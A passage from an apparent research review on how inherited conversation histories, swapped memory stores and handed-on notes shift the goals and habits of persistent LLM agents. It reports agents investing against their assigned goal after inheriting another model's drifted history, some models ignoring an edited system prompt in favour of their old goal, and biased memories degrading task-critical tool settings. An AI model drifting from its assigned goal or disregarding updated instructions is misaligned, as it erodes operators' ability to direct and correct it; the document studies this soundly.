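The recipients inherited a portfolio of low-emission stocks along with the text, so a recipient that did nothing would have scored badly even if the text had no effect on it. This cannot explain why Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash made further investments in the wrong direction, but it may explain some of the drift in models that named the right goal. The system prompt in these runs included an explicit instruction to sell old investments that no longer suited the goal. Without that sentence, GPT-5 mini had trouble returning to the profit goal, so some apparent drift can come from uncertainty about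 what the instruction requires.

In another takeover, GPT-4o mini had instructions to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. It ran for ten more steps after the switch was due, and then a newer model took over. Most newer models recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. The same failure occurred in a run that Qwen3-235B carried out alone from the start. It identified two low-emission stocks it had bought earlier as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues count the failure to sell as goal drift, but it could also be a reluctance to undo earlier decisions, with the aim itself unchanged.

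The result also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the assigned goal was to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages pressed the agent to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable remaining drift. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the histories differed in length, and the models may have had different prior preferences about the goals. The emergency-room experiment used five seeds.

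### A model's own history under a reversed goal

Menon and colleagues also tested each model on a history it had generated itself. The model first pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the original system prompt to minimising emissions, without adding a message to announce the change, and let the same model continue for ten more steps. They also reversed the pressure, so the emails and news now favoured profit. A model passed if its drift from the old profit goal averaged above 0.8 over those last ten steps.

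The GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did so, and in one run it concluded that its investments contradicted its instructions and decided to sell them immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued to pursue profit.

Editing a persistent agent's self-description may therefore not change its behaviour while the old conversation is still in the context. The experiment doesn't show whether the models that failed did not detect the new instruction or detected it but gave more weight to their history. Running the same edited prompt and portfolio in a new session would show how much of the failure came from the old conversation.

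The researchers had expected that models might be influenced more by their own messages than by another model's. The experiment does not test this directly, because no model received another model's history along with the reversed goal. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted GPT-4o mini's drift but abandoned its own earlier goal when the prompt changed, so for that model the source of the text may have mattered less than whether the prompt changed.

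### Swapping models between sessions

The trading experiments took place within one continuous simulation. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies work divided into sessions, where later tasks depend on earlier ones. In one of its three environments, the agent shopped for six compatible products on a shared budget, buying one per session. In the second, it planned a group trip one traveller at a time, and in the third, it answered a series of related research questions.

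Choi and colleagues changed the model after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions in a sequence. The new model received the full history, including the previous model's written reasoning, and continued from the current state of the environment. The researchers compared its results on the remaining tasks with its results on the same tasks when it had handled every session itself. They used three pairs of models: Qwen3.5-4B with Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-4B with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.5-27B with Gemma-4-31B-it.

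In the shopping environment, the small Qwen model completed 12.9% of the remaining tasks with its own history and 47.5% with a history from the large one. The large model's completion rate fell from 62.1% to 28.7% when it was given the small model's history.

To measure changes in habits, the researchers selected features such as the length of search queries and how often the reasoning mentioned the budget. For a source A and a recipient B, the shift in a feature is

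π<sub>A→B</sub> = (v<sub>A→B</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>) / (v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>),

where v<sub>A</sub> and v<sub>B</sub> are the average values when each model uses its own history, and v<sub>A→B</sub> is the recipient's average after it inherits the source's history. A shift of 0 means that the recipient kept its own habit, and a shift of 1 means that it matched the source.

The small Qwen model used an average of 3.82 words per product search with its own history, and the large one used 8.18. After inheriting the large model's history, the small model used about 7.92 words, so

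π = (7.92 − 3.82) / (8.18 − 3.82) = 0.94.

The small model had closed almost the whole gap. The effect also occurred in reverse. When the large model received the small model's history, its searches became shorter and the shift was 0.85.

The measure can fall below 0 if the recipient moves away from the source, or exceed 1 if it moves past the source. It becomes unstable when the two models start with similar habits, because the denominator is then close to 0. The researchers omitted those cases.

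### How much past success explains

A history from a stronger model usually contains more successes, which could help the recipient even if it copies none of the stronger model's habits. For example, a correct purchase leaves the right product and budget for the next session, while a wrong one can make later choices harder.

Choi and colleagues first correlated the change in the recipient's performance after a swap with how much better or worse the source performed than the recipient when each used its own history. The correlation was 0.93 across the pairings and environments. It was 0.91 when they kept only the cases in which the source's and recipient's own histories had the same pattern of success and failure in every session before the swap. Both correlations concern task performance, so they do not measure how much of any habit passed from one model to another.

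The correlation changed little, but the effects shrank much more. In the shopping environment, the large Qwen model's loss fell from 33.4 points to 14.5 once outcomes matched, although only 45 of the 150 task sequences contributed to the matched figure. In travel planning, DeepSeek's loss after inheriting the small Qwen model's history fell from 13.4 points to 0.6. A correlation can stay high when all the effects shrink because it measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep it is. Both of the correlated quantities subtract the recipient's own score, which can by itself create some correlation.

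Past success therefore seems to explain a substantial part of the performance effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The rest does not necessarily come from copied habits, because agents with the same outcome can still end up in different situations. For example, two agents can both fail a shopping task by buying different wrong products, and have different amounts of money left for the next purchase. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that matching the outcomes does not make the histories or environments identical, and that the changes in habits do not prove what caused the changes in performance.

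### Removing the reasoning or summarising the history

Choi and colleagues also edited the history at the swap. In one condition, they removed the source's reasoning but kept its actions, their results and its final answers. In another, Qwen3.5-27B wrote a summary of each earlier session. The table shows the results for the two Qwen models in the shopping environment.

| Recipient and measure | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
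|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, shift in words per search | 0.94 | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Large model, shift in words per search | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Small model, tasks completed (12.9% with its own history) | 47.5% | 17.3% | 10.7% |
| Large model, tasks completed (62.1% with its own history) | 28.7% | 35.9% | 37.0% |

Both edits reduced the transfer of this habit. They also removed most or all of the benefit the small model had gained from the large model's history. The large model recovered only part of its loss, perhaps because it still had to continue from the small model's purchases.

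Even without the reasoning, the small model's searches moved almost halfway towards the large model's. The search commands were still in the record, so the small model could copy them. Removing only the reasoning from an agent's history leaves in its examples of how to act.

A summary can lose useful information along with the examples. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared agents that kept their whole history with chains of agents that passed on only a 300-character note, and found that the chains lost 19% to 48% of the benefit of the history. If the purchasing assistant's choices change when a summary replaces its history, the cause may therefore be lost facts, as it may be after a reset.

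Choi and colleagues' summaries also reached the recipient in a message from the user, whereas the full history presented the source's responses as the recipient's own. The large Qwen model wrote all the summaries, so when it received a summary of one of the small model's sessions, it was reading its own account of the small model's work. These differences make it hard to say which part of the edit reduced the transfer.

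The format of the history can also produce a shift that looks like influence from the source. In the research environment, both Qwen models searched much more after reading summaries than either did with its own full history. The small model's shift was 4.04 and the large model's was −3.93, so the small model appeared to move very far towards the large one, while the large model appeared to move almost as far away from the small one. Choi and colleagues attribute these values to the summaries themselves. Summarising the recipient's own history in the same way would provide a better baseline.

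### What replay can and cannot identify

A replay can show that a particular text is enough to shift a particular model in a particular environment, if the experimenter has controlled for inherited files, stocks or purchases. The single run from GPT-4o mini, together with its portfolio, was enough to make Qwen3-235B, but not GPT-5.1, invest against its assigned goal.

A failure to shift the recipient is harder to interpret, because some models can detect that another author wrote part of their history. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took models' responses to harmless questions and inserted text that contradicted the models' usual preferences. When asked afterwards whether text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never flagged its own text as inserted. It also often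 returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. In some longer histories, hidden formatting marks influenced whether models identified the text as their own. A recipient that keeps its original goal in a replay may therefore do so because the record is unfamiliar, and might be more easily influenced by a history of drift that it had written itself.

Replay does not show that the text caused the original shift. Suppose the purchasing company upgraded its model in month four, and the new model tended to choose cheap suppliers from the start. The logs from months four to six would contain many cheap purchases. If an experimenter replayed all six months to the old model, it might imitate those purchases, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that accumulated memory had caused the shift. The experimenter could check for this by replaying only the first three months.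 If the old model still chose safe suppliers, the records from before the upgrade were not enough to produce the shift.

Replay also doesn't show whether the recipient would ever have produced such a history. The newer models in Menon and colleagues' pressure test hardly drifted in 30 steps of their own work, so the replayed history put them in a situation they had not reached on their own. The result is directly relevant to a company that switches models during a task, but less relevant to how an agent that keeps the same model would change over time.

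It is also unclear whether a replay transfers a new aim or only a pattern to imitate. Longer search queries are a habit and don't show what the agent is trying to achieve. Buying low-emission stocks is closer to an aim, but a model could do so simply because the last 30 steps contain many such purchases. A further test could follow the replay with a different kind of decision that involves the same conflict, such as choosing between a profitable supplier and a low-emission one. A model that had only copied the trading pattern would have little to copy there. The shift would also have to recur in later sessions to count as a value change in the sense used here, but Menon and colleagues measured only the next ten steps of the same simulation after a takeover.

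Swapping histories between unrelated models is a poor substitute for comparing one model before and after an update, because unrelated models can differ in size, training data, writing style and skill, and any of these could change how a recipient responds to an inherited history. Two versions of the same model may have much more in common. In Khraishi and colleagues' reading-comprehension test, swaps among three GPT-5 models had almost no effect, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 4.5 points after inheriting a history from GPT-5 nano. On the instruction-following test, however, GPT-5 nano gained about 10 points from histories written by the other two GPT-5 models, so swaps within a model family do not always have small effects.

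Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations to a new model before an upgrade. For the purchasing assistant, the experimenter would give the same recorded histories and test orders to the old and new versions of its model. If the company has kept the same model throughout, the experimenter can avoid differences between models by swapping memories between agents that run on the same weights.

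## Swapping memories between agents

In a memory swap, one agent receives the memory store of another. In the simplest version, both agents run on the same weights, whereas Choi and colleagues exchanged models with different weights.

Suppose the manufacturer has a purchasing assistant at each of two plants. Both run on the same model with the same weights, but each has spent six months writing its own notes and editing its self-description. Assistant A now takes the cheaper, less safe offer in 65 of 100 test orders, and assistant B does so in 20. The difference must come from something else they have stored. Swapping their notes can show whether the notes are enough to produce it.

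### The design

The experimenter saves the complete state of both agents and runs every test on copies, so that testing leaves nothing in the originals' memories. Let Y(S, M) be the measured tendency of an agent with self-description S and memory M, when the weights, tools, retrieval method and test orders are the same for every agent. The unchanged agents give Y(S<sub>A</sub>, M<sub>A</sub>) and Y(S<sub>B</sub>, M<sub>B</sub>). Exchanging their memory stores creates two hybrids, which give Y(S<sub>A</sub>, M<sub>B</sub>) and Y(S<sub>B</sub>, M<sub>A</sub>). Exchanging their self-descriptions creates the same two hybrids, so these four combinations cover both swaps.

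The experimenter then places each hybrid between its two sources, as Choi and colleagues did with search habits. When B receives A's memory, the share of the distance that it moves towards A is

T = [Y(S<sub>B</sub>, M<sub>A</sub>) − Y(S<sub>B</sub>, M<sub>B</sub>)] / [Y(S<sub>A</sub>, M<sub>A</sub>) − Y(S<sub>B</sub>, M<sub>B</sub>)].

If assistant B takes the cheaper offer in 50 orders after receiving A's notes, then T = (50 − 20) / (65 − 20) = 0.67. If assistant A takes it in 44 orders after receiving B's notes, it has moved (44 − 65) / (20 − 65) = 0.47 of the way towards B. The two shares can differ because the same notes may have more influence under one self-description than under another.

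As after a reset, each test order has to state all the relevant facts, because A's notes may contain information that B's lack.

### One authoritarian donor and twenty recipients

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports memory swaps between agents in a simulated social world. Fifty agents with no assigned goals communicated through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. Each had a fixed self-description and a memory it wrote itself. All ran on one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and the researchers fixed the exact version of its weights before the first run. The software saved each agent's complete state at scheduled checkpoints, and the researchers tested copies outside the simulated world.

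In a separate run, they added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian self-description. They gave the saved copies 40 tasks, which produced 105 measures of personality, and calculated how far each agent was from the average of the ordinary agents. On their scale, 0 is that average and 1 is the farthest the authoritarian agent was from it at any checkpoint.

The researchers began with one ordinary agent. With the authoritarian agent's memory store and its own self-description, it averaged 0.66. The authoritarian agent, with the ordinary agent's memory store and its own self-description, averaged 0.64. They then repeated both swaps with 19 more ordinary agents. The averages over all twenty pairs were:

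| Self-description | Memory store | Distance from the average ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Ordinary agents score above 0 because each differs somewhat from the average. Measured from that starting point, the authoritarian memory moved an ordinary agent

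(0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) = 0.59

of the way to the authoritarian agent's score. The authoritarian self-description moved it 0.53 of the way. Alisch and colleagues describe both as about 60%. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the average difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.02).

The two shares add up to more than 1, so the effects of memory and self-description overlap. This means we can't say that 59% of the authoritarian agent's personality was in its memory and the rest in its self-description. One likely reason for the overlap is that a memory written in the first person can restate the self-description, and moving such a memory also moves part of the self-description.

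A weakness of the scale is that it measures how far an agent is from the average ordinary agent in any direction, and 105 measures allow many directions other than towards the authoritarian agent. When the researchers plotted the agents on the two main dimensions of the battery, the hybrids fell between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one, so much of the movement was probably towards the donor. But some of it could come from the mismatch itself, if an agent answers unusually whenever its memory contradicts its self-description. Giving an ordinary agent the memory of another ordinary agent would show how large that effect is, but the battery tests lacked this control because every pair included the authoritarian agent.

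That agent was also an extreme donor, about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary group. Smaller differences between agents, like those that might develop between two purchasing assistants, could transfer less completely. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that all twenty pairs share one donor, one world and one model, and that another donor's self-description might dominate its memory, or the reverse. They have some evidence that the choice of memory matters. Scores varied more across twenty memories paired with the authoritarian self-description (a standard deviation of 0.075) than across twenty self-descriptions paired with the authoritarian memory (0.043).

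These are personality scores. An agent that gives authoritarian answers to a questionnaire may or may not favour order over other aims when it has to choose.

### Restarting agents in a running world

The battery tests moved only the memory store. Alisch and colleagues also restarted the world from its final state after exchanging both the memory store and the conversation history of two agents, who kept their self-descriptions. They ran this world for 24 hours and compared it with an unchanged continuation. For the authoritarian agent and the ordinary agent from the original pair, the results were:

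| Memory store and conversation history | Self-description | Actions | Items read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 49 | 52 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 4 | 9 |

The authoritarian agent had fallen silent before the original run ended, so inactivity was its normal behaviour by then. The ordinary agent also fell silent when it received the authoritarian agent's memory and history. The agents wrote out their reasoning before each decision to act or stop, and the researchers compared the vocabulary of these passages. After the swap, all 45 passages by the ordinary agent and all 43 by the authoritarian agent resembled the other agent's reasoning more closely than the same agent's own reasoning in the unchanged continuation.

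Alisch and colleagues conclude that live behaviour followed the transplanted state, not the self-description. For this pair, the conversation history alone might explain the silence. A history of repeated decisions to do nothing is easy to continue, and the trading experiments in the previous section suggest that models imitate earlier responses in their context. Moving the history without the memory store would test this. The authoritarian agent also took only 4 actions with the ordinary agent's state, while the ordinary agent took 49, so its self-description may still have limited what it did.

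A second exchange, between two ordinary agents named Leonard and Jacquelynn, is more informative because both were active. The agent that kept Jacquelynn's self-description and received Leonard's memory and history sent 1,148 directed messages, compared with 53 in the unchanged continuation. It sent 37% of them to Leonard's regular partners and 10% to Jacquelynn's, who had previously received all of the agent's directed messages. Mary, one of Leonard's regular partners, sent 574 messages to Leonard's account in the unchanged continuation. After the exchange, she sent none there and 30 to the account that now had Leonard's memory and history.

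Some behaviour stayed with the account. Leonard's account, now with Jacquelynn's memory and history, sent 272 messages, all to Mary. The list of followed accounts had not moved with the rest of the state, so the account still followed Mary and received her posts. An inherited portfolio or contract can remain in the same way when an experimenter changes the records. The account did reply by direct message, as Jacquelynn usually had, whereas Leonard had posted publicly.

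The researchers also exchanged only the self-descriptions of Leonard and Jacquelynn. For each measure, they placed the altered agent between its own unchanged continuation (0) and the donor's (1):

| Measure | Memory and history moved (four agents) | Self-description moved (two agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of direct messages among all messages | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Vocabulary of the reasoning | 0.59 | −0.9 |
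| Personality traits expressed in text | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Number of items read | 0.9 | 1.0 |

On these measures, memory and history together determined how an agent communicated and reasoned, but the self-description had as much influence as they did on how active it was. The averages come from only six restarted agents, drawn from two pairs in one world, over 20 hours. They are also unstable, because some measures could not distinguish an agent from its donor to begin with, and one agent's rate of directed messages moved 4.7 times the distance to its donor's rate.

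Memory appears to have a larger advantage over the self-description in the live results than in the battery, but the two experiments moved different things. The battery results are a guide to what would happen if a developer replaced only an agent's memory store and started a new session. The live results are closer to what would happen if the developer also restored a whole saved conversation.

### Notes left by overworked agents

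*Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, published in 2026 on the economist Alex Imas's site, reports a much smaller transfer, in which a new agent inherits a single note. In the main experiment, each agent learned that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarise a technical document under strict rules. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Half the agents did light work, where a manager gave clear feedback and quickly accepted the summary. The other half did grinding work, where the manager rejected adequate summaries for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. The researchers independently varied how the team was paid, how politely the manager wrote, and whether low performers risked shutdown and replacement.

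The agents then answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7. After grinding work, they were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked under. The shift was roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points, or about 2% to 5% of the scale. The largest standardised effect was 0.6 standard deviations, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was also the only model that became noticeably more favourable to redistribution and labour unions. Pay and the manager's manner made little difference.

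These shifts would normally end with the session. In a follow-up of 320 sessions, the researchers therefore asked agents to write a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance that would work in a different setting. New agents received the notes and did only light work. On average, those with notes written after grinding work expressed more radical attitudes. The researchers call this result preliminary and report its direction but not its size. The size matters because the shifts in the main experiment were small and a note might pass on only part of them.

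The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. One by Gemini 3 Pro included instructions to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to expect arbitrary rules, but also to carry out the task as given. In Tallam's reset experiment, users had directly asked for quick answers, whereas such a note contains no request to question the system. An agent that does so after reading it is therefore not simply obeying a request.

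The wording of the researchers' request may have increased the effect. They asked for the most important things the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized", which encourages it to reflect on the experience. An agent that recorded only formatting rules and search strategies might pass on less of its attitude, or none.

The follow-up also did not test whether the attitude would survive being handed on more than once. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* offers a partial comparison because it tested knowledge of hidden rules rather than attitudes. Its chains of agents lost more from repeatedly rewriting their notes than from the 300-character limit, and lost nothing from the change of agent. When agents wrote each note from the full record of earlier attempts rather than only the previous note, the chains recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. If attitudes behave similarly,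 a shift that depends on a single note could fade as later agents rewrite it, but a shift that any agent can reconstruct from the original logs might last.

### What follows from a swap on equal weights

When two recipients have the same weights, tools, surroundings and questions, any difference between them beyond chance must come through the material the experimenter transferred. If there is such a difference, the material is enough to shift that recipient. The material was a few paragraphs of text in the note experiment and a memory store in the battery tests. In the live restarts, it was both a memory store and a conversation history, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

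Even if a donor's memory is enough to change another agent's behaviour, the donor's own behaviour may not depend on it. The authoritarian agent might have been just as authoritarian with an empty memory, because of its self-description. Giving it an ordinary agent's memory lowered its score from 0.898 to 0.567, but that swap both removed its own records and added ordinary ones. The ordinary records could have moderated the agent even if its own records had no effect. Testing the agent with an empty memory would separate the two effects.

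A swap also does not show where a shift originated. The authoritarian agent had its self-description before it had any memories, and the self-description influenced which events it recorded and how it described them. Alisch and colleagues note that memory and self-description are therefore not independent. Their swap shows that memory can carry the shift, but the shift could have originated in the self-description, as Tallam believes it did in the reset experiment. The weights also affect what an agent writes. Swaps between agents with the same weights cannot measure this effect, so *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) varies the model that writes a memory separately from the model that reads it.

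An experimenter can learn more about the origin of a value shift by controlling how the memories form. Two copies of the purchasing assistant could start with the same self-description and an empty memory store, then spend a month on different kinds of orders. If swapping their notes also swapped their choices, the different orders would have caused the shift through the notes.

The note experiment comes close to this design. Its agents had the same role, and the researchers decided which of them did grinding work. Any systematic difference between the two sets of notes therefore came from the work, at least for models with these weights. Alisch and colleagues used twenty recipients and 105 measures, so they have stronger evidence about how much a whole memory store can transfer, but weaker evidence about what caused the tendency in it.

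### Whether notes cue a role

A model trained on human writing has read many accounts of bad jobs, so when it reads a note about arbitrary rules and having no voice, it may take on the character of a mistreated worker and answer the survey as that character would. On this view, the note gives the model a role to play but doesn't change its preferences. The article accepts much of this objection and says its agents are "roleplaying" in a sense. It also reports that some agents wrote as if they knew they were in a study, which could have encouraged them to give the answers they thought the researchers expected. A reader commenting on the article went further and argued that the result is not preference drift at all, because the model is only completing a familiar pattern.

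The same objection applies to the authoritarian agent. Its memory store is a long first-person record by a distinctive character, so an ordinary agent that reads it has plenty to imitate.

The article replies that an agent's decisions matter even if it makes them in a role. An agent that approves insurance claims while playing a resentful worker still approves or refuses real claims. A role normally ends with the session, but in a persistent agent, a note that the agent reads at the start of every session can revive it. The agent's behaviour could then look as stable as if its values had changed. Removing the note would not distinguish a role from a changed value, because it would undo either one.

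The two explanations predict different behaviour in new situations. A role should affect behaviour mainly where the character would have something to say or do, while a changed priority should affect it wherever the same aims conflict, including in decisions unrelated to the original story.

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used a related test, in which one agent tried to make another's beliefs more extreme over a 30-turn conversation. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target about the belief under discussion, a related belief and an unimportant one, such as whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The target's ratings rose for the first two beliefs but stayed comparatively low and stable for the unimportant one. All three might have risen together if the target had only been drifting towards higher ratings or trying to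 please.

This pattern makes general drift in the ratings less likely, but it does not rule out role-play. The targets in this experiment were explicitly playing people with given ages, religions and political views, and a model that plays a role well also keeps related beliefs consistent. So if a grinding-work note changed answers about unions and inequality but not opinions about the weather, that would fit either role-play or a real change in values.

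A better test would give new agents the same note but present it as written by a human warehouse employee, with no suggestion that it came from an earlier instance. If the shift disappeared, it probably depended on the agent putting itself in the worker's place. If the shift remained, the description of the working conditions would be enough alone to cause it, as political texts were in the experiments by Geng and colleagues, and presenting the note as the agent's own memory would add little.

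The experimenter could also change the agent's position. An agent that had read a note about grinding work could act as the manager, be told to decide quickly, and choose between rejecting a summary without comment and taking the time to explain. For the purchasing assistants, B could receive A's notes about saving money and then, instead of buying for a factory, advise a hospital on whether to buy a cheaper but less reliable generator. If B still favoured the cheaper option more often than before the swap, and kept doing so in later sessions, it would be less plausible that B was just playing A's part. It would still be hard to tell a value from a sufficiently general role, such as that of someone who always puts cost first, by behaviour alone.

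## Altering stored records and what is retrieved from them

A memory swap moves a whole store. If assistant B spends less on purchases after receiving assistant A's notes, an experimenter cannot tell from the swap which notes caused the change or whether their meaning mattered. The experimenter can investigate both questions by changing individual records or by intervening in the steps that bring a record to the model.

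### Following one record

Suppose the purchasing assistant wrote in its second month: "Switching to the cheaper supplier saved 12%. The company cares most about price." The experimenter can intervene at each step between this note and a later order.

| Step | Intervention | What a change in the assistant's choices would show |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stop the agent from adding or editing records after a chosen date | Later records contribute to the shift |
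| Storage | Edit or delete one record | The record contributes, either directly or by affecting which others the search returns |
| Retrieval | Keep the store but return nothing from it | Retrieved records contribute |
| Retrieval | Keep the store but change the search method | The choice of records matters |
| Context | Supply the same saved set of records in every condition | Something other than retrieval differs between the conditions |
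| Action | Insert the note's text directly into the context | The text is enough to shift choices once the model reads it |

If the search always returns the four most relevant records, deleting one of them brings in the fifth, which may contain the same information. The experimenter can avoid this by saving the four retrieved records and editing one of them just before the model reads them.

An agent that keeps writing to memory during the test can also undo the intervention. After a few orders, the assistant might write a new note about savings that replaces the one the experimenter removed. Disabling memory writes in every condition prevents this.

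Direct insertion helps locate a failure. If the assistant buys cheaply when the experimenter inserts the note but not in normal operation, the note could shift its choices but is probably not reaching the context. Buying cheaply only in normal operation would suggest that other records, or the way the software presents them, produce the shift.

### What deletion removes

Deleting the assistant's notes removes their content, but it also shortens the context, changes its layout and removes the signal that the assistant has a history. A change after deletion could come from any of these effects. For example, the heading "Lessons from your first six months" might make the assistant act like an experienced buyer regardless of the text below it.

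In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting a memory with altering it in ways that each left something in place.

| Version | What the experimenter does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied | Deletes the text but keeps its heading | The signal that a history exists |
| Shuffled | Puts the steps of a past task in random order | The words and the length |
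| Corrupted | Distorts or replaces some of the words | The layout and much of the wording |
| Irrelevant | Substitutes text on an unrelated subject | The format and readable language |
| Filler | Substitutes meaningless symbols | The layout |

These versions are imperfect controls. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the corrupted text still contains most of its original advice, so a model could still follow that advice. The irrelevant and filler lines are much shorter than the originals, so they do not control for length. A better control for the purchasing assistant would be notes about delivery times or packaging that are as long and detailed as the originals but have no bearing on the choice between price and safety.

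### Full records and condensed summaries

Zhao and colleagues tested four agent frameworks with 13 models on nine sets of tasks. The frameworks are programs that let a model learn from past tasks without changing its weights. The study distinguished raw trajectories, which are step-by-step records of earlier tasks, from condensed summaries, which are short lessons drawn from such records.

Agents depended strongly on raw trajectories in most tasks that required a series of actions. In one framework, a team of agents running on Qwen3-235B-A22B completed 78.4% of simulated household tasks. The rate fell to 47.8% when the researchers replaced a set of example trajectories with irrelevant ones, but was still 77.6% when they replaced the summaries with filler. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of trajectories that the agents had collected themselves also lowered success, from 75.4% to 47.0%.

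The summaries might have had little effect because the trajectories already contained the same information. To check this, the researchers tested ReasoningBank, a framework that stores only summaries, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four groups of website tasks. Removing the summaries lowered success in all four groups, but corrupting them or replacing them with irrelevant text or filler made little difference and sometimes raised success slightly.

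Some of the benefit of stored records may come from the mere presence of a block of text, so a drop after deletion does not show that the agent used the content. If the purchasing assistant stopped buying cheaply when an experimenter deleted its notes, but continued when they were replaced with symbols, the sentence about price would be a poor explanation of its behaviour.

However, a stable success rate doesn't show that an agent ignored the content, because summaries can help with some tasks and mislead it on others, and these effects can cancel out in the average. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked how large a refund to expect for a cancelled order. In its reasoning, the agent cited a stored tip against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, and it reported the wrong amount. Without the summaries, it opened the details and answered correctly.

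The effect of altering memory also depended on the type of task, and it was small on questions that required combining several facts. On two sets of 100 such questions, Qwen3-32B answered 62 and 48 correctly with its memory intact, and 63 to 65 and 43 to 47 with altered trajectories. The researchers attribute the small effect to knowledge the model already had from training. A purchasing assistant whose weights already favour cheap suppliers could likewise seem unaffected by changes to its notes.

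All these results concern task success, and an agent can often do a task well without advice. A short note could matter more when the agent must choose between two acceptable aims, because its skill does not determine which one to favour.

### Personal memories and professional choices

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied choices of this kind in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They built 105 scenarios in which a model used a software tool for a professional task, and varied what its memory contained about the user's private life. For example, a user who skims novels might ask the model to merge a large product catalogue. The tool offers quick or comprehensive validation, and the user's reading habits are no reason to choose the quick one.

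The scenarios covered five traits, including impatience, frugality and comfort with risk, in seven professional fields. Each ran with no memories, with biased memories that reflected one trait, and with neutral memories of matching length, format and detail. For each memory condition c, the researchers calculated a degradation rate,

r<sub>c</sub> = |D<sub>c</sub>| / |P*|,

where P* is the set of settings critical to the task and D<sub>c</sub> contains those that moved from their no-memory value towards a worse one. If biased memories weaken two of three critical settings, the rate is 2/3.

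Across eight models, the average rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The neutral memories were similar in length and format, so this comparison gives much better evidence that the content mattered than a deletion test does.

Part of the effect came from shared words. A memory about a "quick" routine could make the model more likely to choose a setting called "quick" even if it had formed no general view of the user. The researchers therefore moved biased memories to other scenarios involving the same trait, and checked that these memories shared no terms with the new request or the tool's options. The excess over the neutral rate fell from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by more than half, from 0.430 to 0.177, for GPT-5.4.

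The researchers got these results by inserting the memories directly into the system prompt. They also tested two models with three memory frameworks that automatically select what to store and retrieve.

| How the memory reached the model | GPT-5.4, neutral | GPT-5.4, biased | Gemini 3.1 Pro, neutral | Gemini 3.1 Pro, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct insertion | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
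| Mem0 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| MemPalace | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| SimpleMem | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.72 |

The effect survived storage and retrieval, but the gap between the first row and the others does not measure how much of it was lost, because the text also changed. A simulated user revealed the trait in a three-turn conversation, and the framework then wrote its own record. According to Dabas and colleagues, the frameworks often dropped the personal setting and stored the preference as a general directive. In a sample conversation, the user also asked the assistant for immediate answers to casual questions, which is close to an instruction. Inserting the framework's own record directly would separate the effect of rewriting from that of retrieval.

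The researchers also examined the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B, the numbers it computes while processing text. They recorded them just before the model chose a critical setting. For each trait, they averaged the activations under instructions to follow the trait, did the same under instructions to do the opposite, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, v. They then measured how far memories M moved the activations along it:

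π<sub>M</sub> = (a<sub>M</sub> − a<sub>0</sub>) · v / ‖v‖,

where a<sub>M</sub> and a<sub>0</sub> are the activations with and without the memories. Biased memories moved them further than neutral ones for all five traits. In 66 scenarios where biased memories had worsened the setting, the researchers pushed the activations the opposite way, which restored the correct value in 49.

This suggests that the model processed the memories somewhat like explicit instructions. The intervention is weaker evidence that the memories worked only through this direction, because a push towards caution might restore a careful setting whatever had caused the careless one. The model computes its activations afresh from its weights and context, so they are not a separate carrier, and removing the memories would remove their contribution to the activations.

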